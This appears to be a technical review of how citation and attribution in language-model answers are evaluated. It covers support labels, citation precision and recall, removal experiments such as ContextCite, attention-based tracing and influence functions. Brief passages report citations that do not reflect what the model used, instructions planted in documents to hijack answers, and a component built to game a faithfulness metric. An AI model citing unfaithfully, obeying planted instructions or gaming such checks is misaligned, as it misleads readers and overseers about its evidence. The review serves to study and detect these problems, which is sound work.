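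Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split biographies into short claims and had people label each one "supported" by Wikipedia, "not supported" or "irrelevant" to the request. For an answer y, the score is:

f(y) = (claims in y that the source supports) / (all claims in y)

Irrelevant claims stay in the total, so they lower the score. The formula weights every claim equally and assumes the source doesn't contradict itself.

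Yue and colleagues' scale, AttrScore, instead separates the reasons for failure. A claim is "attributable" if the reference fully supports it, "contradictory" if the two conflict, and "extrapolatory" if the reference doesn't contain enough information. The scales would label some claims about the Harrow Point lighthouse as follows:

| Claim and source | Two-way | FActScore | AttrScore |
|---|---|---|---|
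| It opened in 1871; the county page gives 1871 | Attributable | Supported | Attributable |
| The tower is 40 metres tall; the register gives 31 | Not attributable | Not supported | Contradictory |
| The tower is 40 metres tall; the page gives no height | Not attributable | Not supported | Extrapolatory |
| The village bakery opens at seven; its website agrees | Attributable | Irrelevant | Attributable |

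Readers should probably reject a claim that its source contradicts, but a claim that its source neither supports nor contradicts may only need a better source. When Min and colleagues examined 30 "not supported" claims from the search service Perplexity, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted 13 of them. For seven others, Wikipedia usually didn't mention something it would be expected to mention if it were true, and another three were annotators' mistakes.

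AttrScore has no label for a partly supported claim. Some researchers use "full", "partial" and "none", but Min and colleagues split sentences into smaller claims instead, because people may disagree about what "partial" covers. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) uses "supportive", "insufficient", "contradictory" and "irrelevant". Here "irrelevant" describes the passage, whereas in FActScore it describes the claim, so a product that uses the label has to specify which one it describes.

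### Labels for how a source supports a claim

All these scales put every supported claim in one category. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue that labels should also show how the source supports the claim. They gave four commercial systems a report on an invented company, Acme, that included the words "Total revenue reached $847.2 million", and asked for Acme's second-quarter 2025 revenue.

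One system repeated the figure, and another quoted it with the words around it. A third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that revenue was US$847.2 million, which fits the question better but assumes that the user meant total revenue. An ordinary checker could mark all four answers "supported", even though only the fourth relies on such an assumption. Answering whether Acme is doing well would take more interpretation, because the system would have to choose which figures to judge by.

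Sarkar and colleagues suggest labels such as direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on an added assumption. Suppose the source is "The cat sat on the mat". Answering "a mat" when asked what the cat sat on is a quotation, and concluding that the cat can sit is a deduction. The claim that an animal sat on the mat depends on the assumption that a cat is an animal. A reader could skim the quotations and spend more time on claims that rest on assumptions.

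Sarkar and colleagues offer this as a proposal, without user data. They have not settled on a list of labels or tested whether annotators can apply them consistently or whether readers benefit from them. They acknowledge that almost any inference can be described as needing an unstated premise. Even the deduction about the cat assumes that whatever happens is possible. If annotators applied the assumption label to every such inference, it would cover nearly everything except quotations and close paraphrases, and readers would learn little from it.

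### Citation precision and recall

Benchmarks usually measure support with citation precision and recall. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines precision as the share of cited passages that contain information relevant to the claim. Recall is 1 if the cited passages together fully support the claim, 0.5 if they support part of it and 0 if they support none of it. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

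Suppose a new answer about the lighthouse has these citations:

| Claim | Passages cited | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1871 | The county page | 1/1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thomas Vane, an engineer from Leith, designed it | A page naming Vane as the engineer who designed it; a page about paintwork | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The tower is 31 metres tall | The coastguard register; two pages about the harbour | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 |

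The averages are 0.61 for precision, 0.83 for recall and 0.67 for F1. The claims about Vane and the tower have the same F1, but a reader can check the tower's height after skipping two useless pages and can't check Vane's origins from the citations at all. The scores also depend on how a benchmark treats partial support. If partial support counted as failure, the recall and F1 for the claim about Vane would drop to 0, and the average F1 would fall to 0.50.

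### The right document but the wrong passage

A model can cite while it writes or choose its evidence before writing, or a separate search can add evidence afterwards. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) note in *Citation Failure in LLMs* that citing while writing is the simplest and fastest method, because one step produces both the answer and the citations. Choosing evidence first ties each part of the answer to particular passages but needs more calls to the model. Adding evidence afterwards works on an answer from any model, but, as Wallat and colleagues argued, the search does not identify what the model used to produce the answer.

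Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested several of these approaches with FullCite, a framework that requires the model to follow every claim with a document's identifier and a word-for-word excerpt. One version relies on the prompt alone. Another restricts the model's choice of tokens so that the excerpt must come from the document. A third lets the model write freely and then replaces an inexact excerpt with the closest match in the cited document. They also tested a method that writes the whole answer before searching the documents for matching sentences.

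The tests used about 2,800 questions from ASQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and ExpertQA (32 fields). Each cell below gives the F1 for citing the right documents, then the score for matching the passages marked as evidence, both out of 100. The first three rows are for the open model Qwen3-8B, and the last uses answers from Gemma-3-12B.

| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
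| Prompt alone | 34 / 13 | 58 / 6 | 56 / 6 |
| Restricted tokens | 75 / 55 | 43 / 17 | 66 / 27 |
| Repaired excerpts | 81 / 62 | 49 / 24 | 54 / 28 |
| Search after writing | 94 / 75 | 47 / 17 | 83 / 33 |

The document score is higher in every cell. Part of the gap comes from the task, since each ASQA question came with only 1.6 documents on average, while each document contains many possible excerpts. The passage score also measures overlap with marked text, so an excerpt that supports the claim equally well but uses different words can score poorly. Still, passage scores of 6 with the prompt alone suggest that a small model's excerpt is a poor guide to where the evidence is.

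Models also tended to cite documents near the start of the prompt. On BioASQ, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of five documents, compared with the 40% expected if position and relevance made no difference. Under stricter citation rules, the system gave up on about 40% of ASQA questions after failing to produce a valid citation. With the prompt alone, models often answered yes/no questions without citing anything. Both models in the study were small, and larger ones may do better.

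### How much text to cite

If models struggle to find the exact sentence, a designer could have them cite larger passages. Wang and colleagues tested four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. They gave the models complete documents divided into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and the models answered 585 questions, citing chunks by number. Because larger chunks contain more text, the researchers compared only claims whose citations covered similar numbers of sentences in total.

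In all 16 combinations of model and amount of text, the best chunk size for citations was larger than the smallest available. In 12 of them, it was four or eight sentences, about a paragraph. For Llama-3.3-70B, among claims citing 8 to 15 sentences, F1 rose from 0.37 with single sentences to 0.67 with eight-sentence chunks. Using the best chunk size for citations changed answer correctness by only −2.3% to +4.4%.

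The scoring accounts for some of the improvement. A chunk counts towards precision if any part of it is relevant, so longer chunks are more likely to count. Wang and colleagues respond that recall, which doesn't have this bias, peaked below the largest chunk size in 15 of the 16 combinations. That is good evidence against using very long citations, but it doesn't show how much of the gain over single sentences came from the lenient precision rule.

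They also did not measure how long people take to check a citation. A single well-chosen sentence would be quicker to read than a paragraph, but the models rarely produced one. Among claims citing 8 to 15 sentences, when the models cited individual sentences, they cited about nine on average, and only 30% to 39% of those were relevant. A reader would have to find about nine sentences across the document and discard most of them.

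### Citations that leave out evidence

A correct answer can have incomplete citations, which Buchmann and Gurevych call citation failure. They distinguish this from response failure, where the answer itself is wrong and no citation could support it. In their example of citation failure, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A model that gives this date but cites only the second document has answered correctly without giving the reader everything needed to verify the answer.

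The CiteControl benchmark gives a model about 20 documents and specifies in advance which ones the answer needs. Recall is the share of those needed documents that the model cites, counting only questions it answered correctly. When one document was enough, all models with at least 3 billion parameters had recall above 95%. On questions that required two to four linked facts, recall was 87.0% for GPT-5.2 and 49.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. Models tended to cite the document containing the final answer and omit those needed for earlier steps. Some omissions are harmless because many readers already know the missing fact, such as that Kinshasa is the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but models could also omit the source for a less familiar step.

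On CiteControl, a retriever that compares texts by meaning beat the three Llama models' own citations by at least six points on average, but Qwen3-8B's and Qwen3-32B's own citations beat the retriever. Combining a model's citations with retrieval and signals from inside the model gave the best average results for all six models tested.

Partial support is also common on harder questions. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examines 4,649 genuine citations that three models produced when answering unsolved questions in biomedicine. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7% and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. One model, DeepSeek-V4, produced 72% of the citations, so these percentages mostly describe that model. Unsolved questions are also a hard test, because there may be no paper that fully supports an answer.

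### Passages too weak for the claim

A passage can be on the right subject and still be too cautious or narrow to justify the claim. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that says Ebola's basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects, is 2.0, but cites a source that gives a range of 1.5 to 2.0. Another answer cites a trial in children as evidence about patients in general.

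Wang and colleagues built 198 pairs of claims to test whether automatic judges detect overstatement. Each pair shares a passage, which justifies one claim but not a slightly stronger version. The stronger version might turn an association into a cause, "may" into "will", a subgroup into everyone, an old finding into a current one, or a range into an exact figure. A judge fails if it scores the stronger claim at least as high as the justified one.

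Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash failed on 47.2% of pairs overall when prompted to judge only whether the passage supported the claim. The failure rate fell to 24.5% when they were prompted to judge whether the passage was strong enough to warrant the claim's wording. Changes to numbers, dates and degrees of certainty were harder to detect than changes from association to cause.

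These rates don't measure how often judges accept exaggerated claims in ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues chose passages where the limits were visible. Ties also count as failures, so a judge that rejected both claims would fail even though it hadn't accepted the exaggeration. Still, the improvement from changing the prompt suggests that "Does this passage support the claim?" is too loose a question for a labeler.

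### Support without contribution

All these benchmarks compare a claim with a text, so the score is the same whether the model relied on the passage, ignored it or never received it. Buchmann and Gurevych designed their task to require models to cite the relevant documents even when they can answer from training alone. A model could therefore get a perfect score even if all its citations were post-rationalized.

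On questions with several linked facts, models cited better when their training data contained the relevant information. Buchmann and Gurevych had expected the opposite, because the models would have less need for the documents. In the FullCite tests, the method that searched for evidence after writing the answer had the highest scores on ASQA, although it selected sentences that matched a finished answer. A high support score therefore doesn't show that the cited text shaped the answer.

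VeriTrail comes closer to tracing a claim's origin, because it searches only texts that were inputs to the steps that produced the final answer. If a section summary supports a claim but the book doesn't, the model probably introduced the error when it wrote that summary. But VeriTrail can show only that a sentence was available to the model, not that the model used it.

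## Experiments that remove or alter the evidence

To find out whether a system used a passage, a tester can remove or alter the passage, rerun the system and see whether the output changes. In the Harrow Point lighthouse example, deleting the county page from the assistant's prompt tests whether the page contributed to the claim, and deleting it from the labeler's input tests whether it contributed to the label.

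With any product, the tester can let the system write a new answer and compare it with the old one. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can instead keep the original answer fixed and calculate how probable it is after the change. This detects effects that comparing answers would miss. For example, if deleting the county page lowered the probability of "1871" from 0.9 to 0.6, the model would probably still write "1871".

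### Removing the evidence and keeping only the evidence

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks in which people marked the text that justified each answer, introduced two measures for such tests. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the tester removes the evidence. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester removes everything else. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) writes them as:

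comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the full input, r is the evidence, and m is the probability of the model's original output. Suppose a labeler reads the claim about 1871 together with different sets of pages:

| Pages the labeler reads | Probability of "supported" |
|---|---|
| The county page and two others | 0.90 |
| The two others only | 0.30 |
| The county page only | 0.85 |

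The county page has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A high comprehensiveness is good, whereas sufficiency should be low, because a small drop means the evidence was almost enough by itself.

The two measures detect different problems. If a claim needs two pages and the system shows only one, the probability will fall both when that page is removed and when it is the only page kept. If another page contains the same fact, the page shown will look sufficient, but removing it will barely change the probability.

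When the evidence is a set of highlighted words, the result also depends on how many words the tester removes. ERASER therefore repeats the test with different amounts, such as the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and averages the drops. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often removing the highlighted words changes the model's prediction, and compares that with how often removing the same number of random words does. The test needs a comparison of this kind, because a drop of 0.60 means little if removing any other page causes a drop of 0.55.

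### What unnatural inputs do to the test

Removing words can leave broken sentences unlike anything in the model's training data. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) warns that the output may then change because the input is strange rather than because important information is missing. Removing whole sentences can also change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

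In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid passages from a model in two ways and measured the change in the log-probability of its original answer. When they replaced a random passage with blank tokens, the answer lost 0.03 nats per token, so each token's typical probability fell by about 3%. When they replaced every token in a passage with the same average vector, the loss was 1.70 nats per token, a fall of about 82% in probability, whichever passage they hid. A tester who used only the average vector would wrongly conclude that every passage was vital.

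*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes a gentler method that keeps every token but sets some of the numbers representing it to zero. It zeroes more of these numbers for tokens rated as more important. *Noiser* (2025) uses this method in its evaluation, partly because the original measures treat every removed token as equally important. Partly zeroed tokens are still unusual inputs, so the method reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

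A developer could also exploit the unnatural inputs to get a better score. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a component that detects whether text has been removed from an input and adjusts the model's confidence to raise the score. On questions about medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's accuracy on complete inputs. A high score is therefore weak evidence if the developer had a reason to optimize for it.

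Retrieved documents are easier to test by deletion than individual words. A prompt with four documents is as natural as one with five, so deleting a document changes little besides removing its content.

### How ContextCite estimates influence

Testing every document or sentence separately takes one run per source and can miss duplicated facts. ContextCite removes random groups of sources and works out from the results how much each one matters. The steps are:

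1. Split the documents in the prompt into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random subset, keeping each source with probability 1/2.
3. Keep the model's original statement fixed, and calculate its probability p given the remaining sources.
4. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Unlike probabilities, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a sum of effects can't produce an impossible value.
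5. Repeat the second to fourth steps, typically 32 times in all.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present. The weight of each source is its attribution score.

The linear model computes the log-odds as b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, where each vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it is absent. Suppose the fitted model for "The lighthouse opened in 1871" has b = −3, a weight of 4 for a sentence on the county page, 2 for a sentence in a shipping notice, and zero for every other source. With both sentences present, the log-odds are 3, which is a probability of 0.95. Removing only the county sentence lowers the log-odds to −1 and the probability to 0.27. Removing only the shipping notice sentence lowers the log-odds to 1 and the probability to 0.73.

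Ordinary regression would need more runs than there are sources. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed grows with k log(d), where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter. In one of the paper's examples, 32 runs were enough for a text with 98 sentences. ContextCite can reuse the same runs for every other statement in the answer.

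Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and answers by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the highest-scoring sources and measured how far the log-probability of each statement fell. They also checked whether the scores could rank the effects of new random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including one that scored each source by its similarity in meaning to the statement. Many systems that add citations after an answer is written search for passages in much the same way, so this is evidence that the most similar text is often not the text that influenced the model. However, both ContextCite and these tests define influence by what happens when text is removed.

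Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran a more independent test by hiding instructions in documents to hijack the model's answer, so they knew which source was responsible. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks of one type on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of handwritten attacks and 85% of attacks optimized by a program.

ContextCite can give low scores to passages that plainly support a statement. When Llama-3-8B read a Wikipedia article about the Australian politician Robert Askin and answered that he represented the Liberal Party, the top source scored 0.04, compared with 34.3 for a sentence about the arrest of a gambling company's director. The model may have known Askin's party from training, or the article may have mentioned it so often that no single sentence mattered. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list both situations as weaknesses, and a low score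 could result from either.

The ContextCite paper also describes a weakness that affects labels on separate claims. Suppose an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The model can work out the age from its own previous sentence, which ContextCite leaves in place. The method may therefore find no source for the age, even though the birth year came from a document. Users can check for some failures by holding back a few random removals and testing whether the fitted model predicts their effects.

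### Faster methods

Running a model 32 more times for each answer is too expensive for many products. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) choose each removal based on earlier results instead of at random, so more runs test the sources that look important. Their method needed up to 30% fewer runs than existing methods to produce attributions of the same quality or better.

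Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, present AT2, a method that needs removals only for training. As a language model writes, its attention heads assign weights to earlier tokens, which determine how much information each head takes from each token. Some heads focus on the relevant text and others on seemingly unrelated words, so AT2 learns how much to rely on each head by comparing attention weights with the results of removals. Training takes about 64,000 runs, from 2,000 examples with 32 removals each. After that, tracing a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run, and the results are about as good as those of methods that use many removals.

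OmniTrace skips the training as well. It adds up the attention on each source over the last third of the model's layers, giving every head equal weight. Its developers chose this setting using Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. On that model, hiding the sources OmniTrace ranked highest had 77% to 96% of the effect of hiding those chosen by testing each source separately. On documents with MiniCPM-o 4.5, the figure was only 23%. Learning a weight for each head raised it to 96%, so the model's attention did contain the information, but mostly in other layers. Attention can thus replace removal experiments, but developers still need to run some to check whether it works for their model.

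None of these shortcuts guarantees a particular accuracy. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove such a guarantee for estimating the effect of removing each token separately. Their method weakens tokens slightly instead of deleting them, then predicts the effect of full deletion from the rates of change. The number of runs needed to keep the error within about ε grows as √log(1/ε) / ε, regardless of prompt length, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues also prove that no method of the same general kind can do substantially better.

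The guarantee requires the model to be "stable", which roughly means that the combined effects of groups of tokens shrink quickly as the groups get larger. Liaw and colleagues found signs of stability in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and note that it depends on the method used to reduce a token's influence.

### Planting a cited phrase in another document

Wallat and colleagues added text to documents to test whether a model would cite a document merely because it contained the right words. They used Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation. The questions came from NaturalQuestions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. For each of 1,444 questions, the model received the five best-matching passages and wrote an answer with citations. It attached most citations to short phrases, with a median length of four tokens.

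The researchers then took a cited phrase, appended it to a different document and asked the question again. In one case, they had asked Command-R+ who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and it had answered "Carl Weathers", citing documents 1 and 2. They added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and included that passage as an extra document. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage as well as documents 1 and 2.

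They used three kinds of document. Random documents came from searches for other questions, and the researchers added them to the original five. The other two kinds were already in the prompt, and the altered version replaced the original:

| Document that received the phrase | Questions tested | Phrase appeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered document for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
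| Relevant according to the model, but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages cover only cases where the original phrase appeared again. Wallat and colleagues discarded the rest, about a third, because the model may have produced a new answer in a different way, and because they could no longer compare citations for the same statement.

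A citation of an altered document would be legitimate if the added phrase gave the model enough information to answer. To check, Wallat and colleagues took the cases where the model had cited the altered document and ran it again with only that document. The model reproduced the phrase in 57 of 273 cases when given an altered document that was relevant but previously uncited, and in 111 of 273 when given the document it had originally cited. Wallat and colleagues had expected a figure near zero for the altered documents and a higher one for the originals. They conclude that most altered documents did not contain the claim, but suggest that the phrase may sometimes have worked as a hint, or that the model may have answered from memory.

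#### What the 57% measures

Wallat and colleagues summarize their result as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". The 57% is the share of cases in which the model cited a document that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, by pasting the answer onto the end. Documents in normal use aren't altered this way, so the figure isn't a rate for ordinary citations. It also comes from the kind of document that produced the highest rate, and the rate for random documents was 12%.

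The experiment didn't test the model's original citations. In the *Rocky* example, the experiment shows that the citation of the Nixon passage was wrong, but not whether the model took the actor's name from documents 1 and 2. Two of the model's three citations were faithful if it used those documents, and none were if it answered from memory. So the true rate for ordinary citations could be lower or higher than 57%.

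Some of the altered documents are also harder to judge because they are relevant to the question. If a passage describes Apollo Creed's role in the film without naming the actor, and ends with the words "Carl Weathers", a person might reasonably take it as evidence for the answer. No one could reasonably read the passage about Nixon that way, so the 12% is clearer evidence of citation by word matching, even though it is the less striking number.

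The experiment tested only Command-R+, which the researchers ran in a compressed form to fit on one graphics card. The results show that a model trained to cite its sources can cite a document because it contains the right words, but the experiment didn't measure how often other models do this.

### Comparing cited sources with influential ones

Yan and colleagues tested ordinary citations more directly. They asked models to cite their sources, hid the cited parts of the input and measured how much less probable the answer became. They then hid the same number of parts that OmniTrace had ranked as most influential. The inputs were videos, audio clips and collections of 15 passages and images from long documents. They replaced hidden video with black frames and hidden audio with silence to keep the timing of everything else the same. All results are relative to hiding random parts.

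With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding the parts OmniTrace chose had a larger effect than hiding the parts the model cited, 3.1 times as large on audio and 1.7 times as large on documents. On video, the two effects were about equal. Of 120 audio answers that cited a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions. Asking for citations also reduced the model's accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%.

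MiniCPM-o 4.5's citations did better. On audio, OmniTrace's choices still had the larger effect, at 0.098 nats per token against 0.064 for the model's citations. On video and documents, the parts the model cited had a larger effect than the parts OmniTrace chose. The gap was large for documents, at 0.267 for the cited parts (over the answers with citations) and 0.105 for OmniTrace's choices (over all answers).

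One reason is that OmniTrace was a weak method to compare against here. Choosing passages similar to the answer gave 0.248, and testing each source separately gave 0.451. But for single sentences, hiding the source that MiniCPM-o had cited had an effect of 0.907, compared with 0.736 for hiding the source chosen by testing each one. The comparison is imperfect because the 0.907 figure covers only answers that contained citations, but it still suggests that some models' citations of documents identify text that strongly affects the sentence. Whether citations reflect influence depends on the model and the type of source, so a result for one model on audio is a poor guide to another model's citations of text.

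The same experiments show how much a passage's support for an output can differ from its influence on that output. For Qwen2.5-Omni, hiding the document passages that people had marked as evidence had an effect of 0.211, compared with 0.348 for the passages OmniTrace chose. For MiniCPM-o, hiding the passages people had marked had the larger effect, 0.334 compared with 0.105.

#### Recording citations and influence separately

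Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, propose recording both properties for every retrieved document. Their system checks whether the cited documents match those that a benchmark lists as necessary. Separately, it removes each document, generates a new answer and measures how much the wording and citations change. Each document then gets one of four verdicts:

| | Removing it changes the output | Removing it changes little |
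|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

This is a useful format for an audit, because a single citation score can't separate these cases. The evidence for a gap between citation and influence is much weaker, since it consists of one worked example. Faizan and Alharthi ran the system on 7,405 questions and report 53.53% accuracy and a citation score of 71.55%, but they turned off the removal tests for that run to save computation.

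In that example, the model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents the benchmark lists. According to the removal tests, one of those citations was "hallucinated", and seven of the eight uncited documents were influential.

Those verdicts depend heavily on how the system measures influence. The score, which has a maximum of 1, weights changes in the answer's words at 0.8 and changes in its citations at 0.2. The average over the ten documents was 0.97, so the lowest score must have been at least about 0.7. Removing almost any document seems to have made the model rewrite most of its answer, whether or not the nationalities changed. The system also sets its threshold at the median score or above, so it normally labels about half the documents influential, however small their effects.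 The cited document with the "hallucinated" verdict may have strongly affected the answer and still scored just below the threshold.

A better version would measure the probability of the answer, as ContextCite does. Faizan and Alharthi acknowledge this and explain that their software did not provide token probabilities.

### Labels that ignore the evidence

A labeler can reach its verdict from the claim alone. Testers first noticed this with FEVER, a collection of claims that people wrote by restating or altering facts from Wikipedia. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues found that classifiers shown only the claims could compete with top systems that also read the evidence. The classifiers could predict many verdicts from the wording. For example, people often made a claim false by adding a phrase such as "did not", so a classifier could learn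 to reject claims with that phrase.

To remove this shortcut, Schuster and colleagues built a test set in which each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. A classifier that ignores the evidence must give the same verdict both times, so it can be right only half the time. Models trained on FEVER did much worse on this set.

A labeler that is a language model may also rely on memory instead of the page. Withholding the page and changing it test this in different ways. For the claim that the lighthouse opened in 1871, three labelers might behave like this:

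| Labeler | With the county page | With no page | With the page changed to 1884 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies only on the page | Supported | Not enough information | Contradicted |
| Uses memory only when there is no page | Supported | Supported | Contradicted |
| Ignores the page | Supported | Supported | Supported |

A tester who only withheld the page could not tell the second labeler from the third. When the second labeler has a page, the page does determine its label, so the page can be an honest explanation of that label, but the labeler still should not print "supported" when there is nothing to support the claim. Invented subjects, such as this lighthouse, help separate the remaining causes. Memory can't explain a "supported" label on a claim about a place that doesn't exist, so if the labeler still prints one without a page, the wording of the claim is the likely reason.

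The measures from ERASER can mislead here unless the tester also runs the labeler with no evidence. Suppose a labeler gives "supported" a probability of 0.90 whatever it reads. The page's comprehensiveness is 0, which correctly suggests that the page had no effect. But its sufficiency is also 0, the ideal result for evidence that is enough by itself, even though the labeler would give the same probability with a blank page.

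Changing the evidence can also change how accurate a labeler is. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B judge whether its own answers were correct, using 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. It judged them once with all the documents and once with only the sources that ContextCite had identified as most influential on each answer. Its scores separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better with the selected sources, so the text it read affected its verdicts, at least across the whole set. Influential passages can also help identify errors, because a claim is more likely to be wrong if the text that led to it doesn't support it.

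### Removing texts from the training data

A model can also make a claim because of a text it was trained on, but removing that text is much harder than removing a document from a prompt. The direct test would be to retrain the model without it. The datamodels method, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe as a close relative of ContextCite, trains models on many random subsets of the data and fits a linear model to the results. It needs a whole training run for each subset, while ContextCite needs only one run of a finished model for each random removal.

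Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If θ stands for the model's parameters and z for one of n training texts, the estimated effect of removing z is:

f(θ without z) − f(θ) ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here f is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of "1871", and L is the model's training error on the text. ∇ is the rate at which each quantity changes with the parameters, and H describes the curvature of the average error. A text gets a large score if learning from it pushed the parameters in a direction that strongly affects the claim.

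A small example shows how the estimate works. Suppose a model has one parameter, the average of the training values 2, 4, 6 and 8, which is 5, and the training error for each value is half its squared distance from the parameter. The slope of the error for 8 is 5 − 8 = −3, and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing 8 will change the average by −3/4 = −0.75. The true average without 8 is 4, a change of −1. With thousands of values, the gap would be tiny. The estimate is much harder for language models, because they have billions of parameters and their training error doesn't have the simple bowl shape it has here. Liaw and colleagues cite work on accuracy guarantees for influence functions, but that work covers problems with this bowl shape.

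Influence estimates and text matching measure different things. OLMoTrace finds only word-for-word matches, so if the model learned the lighthouse's opening date from a French guidebook that worded it differently, OLMoTrace would miss the guidebook. An influence function could in principle give the guidebook a high score.

Xia and colleagues traced verbal confidence to training texts using a method that resembles an influence function without the curvature term. The method only estimates what would happen in training. Confirming the estimate would require training a model without the general texts about confidence and checking whether its stated confidence changed.

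## Tests of the reasons models write for their labels and confidence

A tester can delete a passage from a labeler's input and see whether the label changes. The labeler's written reason is harder to test because it often comes after the label, so deleting it would not change the label. Researchers instead change the input and check whether the reason mentions the change, or they check whether the reason helps an observer predict the labeler's other decisions.

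### Explaining why a verdict is uncertain

Fact-checking systems usually give reasons for a verdict but express doubt about it only as a number or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, built a system called CLUE to explain the doubt. A language model reads a claim with two passages and chooses between "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". CLUE works in four steps:

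1. It takes the model's probability p for each verdict and computes the entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is larger when the probabilities are more evenly spread.
2. It looks for related phrases in each pair of texts, using the attention head in the last layer that matters most to the verdict. Words with strong attention between them form a group, and each group yields a pair of phrases, one from each text.
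3. A second model, GPT-4o, tags each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. CLUE puts the three pairs with the strongest attention into a prompt. The first model then writes its verdict, followed by an explanation of how those pairs affect its confidence.

If the verdicts "supports", "refutes" and "neutral" have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80 nats. With 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 it is 0.94, and the maximum, when all three are equally likely, is 1.10. The entropy doesn't depend on which verdict has which probability. It is 0.94 whether the model splits 0.5 and 0.4 between "supports" and "refutes" or between "supports" and "neutral". In the first case the sources probably conflict, and in the second they may not contain enough information, so a reader would need to respond differently.

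Suppose the labeler reads a claim that the Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871, a county page with the same year, and a harbour report that the lamp was first lit in 1874. CLUE might pair the claim's date with the county page's (agreeing), the claim's with the harbour report's (disagreeing), and the two sources' dates with each other (disagreeing). The explanation could then be that the county page supports the claim but the harbour report's later date makes the verdict less certain. A reader would then know to compare the county page with the harbour report.

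The explanation may still give the wrong cause for the uncertainty. CLUE selects phrase pairs by their importance to the verdict, but the most important phrases may not be the ones that made it uncertain. GPT-4o supplies the tags, and it may find a conflict that had no effect on the labeler. Sun and colleagues also tried tagging with a smaller open model and found only a small drop in quality.

The model that writes the explanation doesn't always use the pairs it receives, either. Sun and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which also reduces the model's attention to everything outside the chosen phrases while it writes. Even with this steering, explanations mentioned at most 44% of the supplied pairs on average, and in that setting 53% of the pairs they mentioned had not been supplied. CLUE also covers only uncertainty that comes from agreement and conflict among the texts, not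 from missing evidence or a conflict between a passage and the model's memory.

### Whether the explanation mentions what changed the uncertainty

To measure faithfulness, Sun and colleagues insert a random adjective or adverb into the input, run the model again and record how far the entropy moves in either direction. They also record whether the new explanation contains the inserted word. A faithful explanation should be more likely to contain a word that moved the entropy a lot. Their score, Entropy-CCT, is the correlation between the two records:

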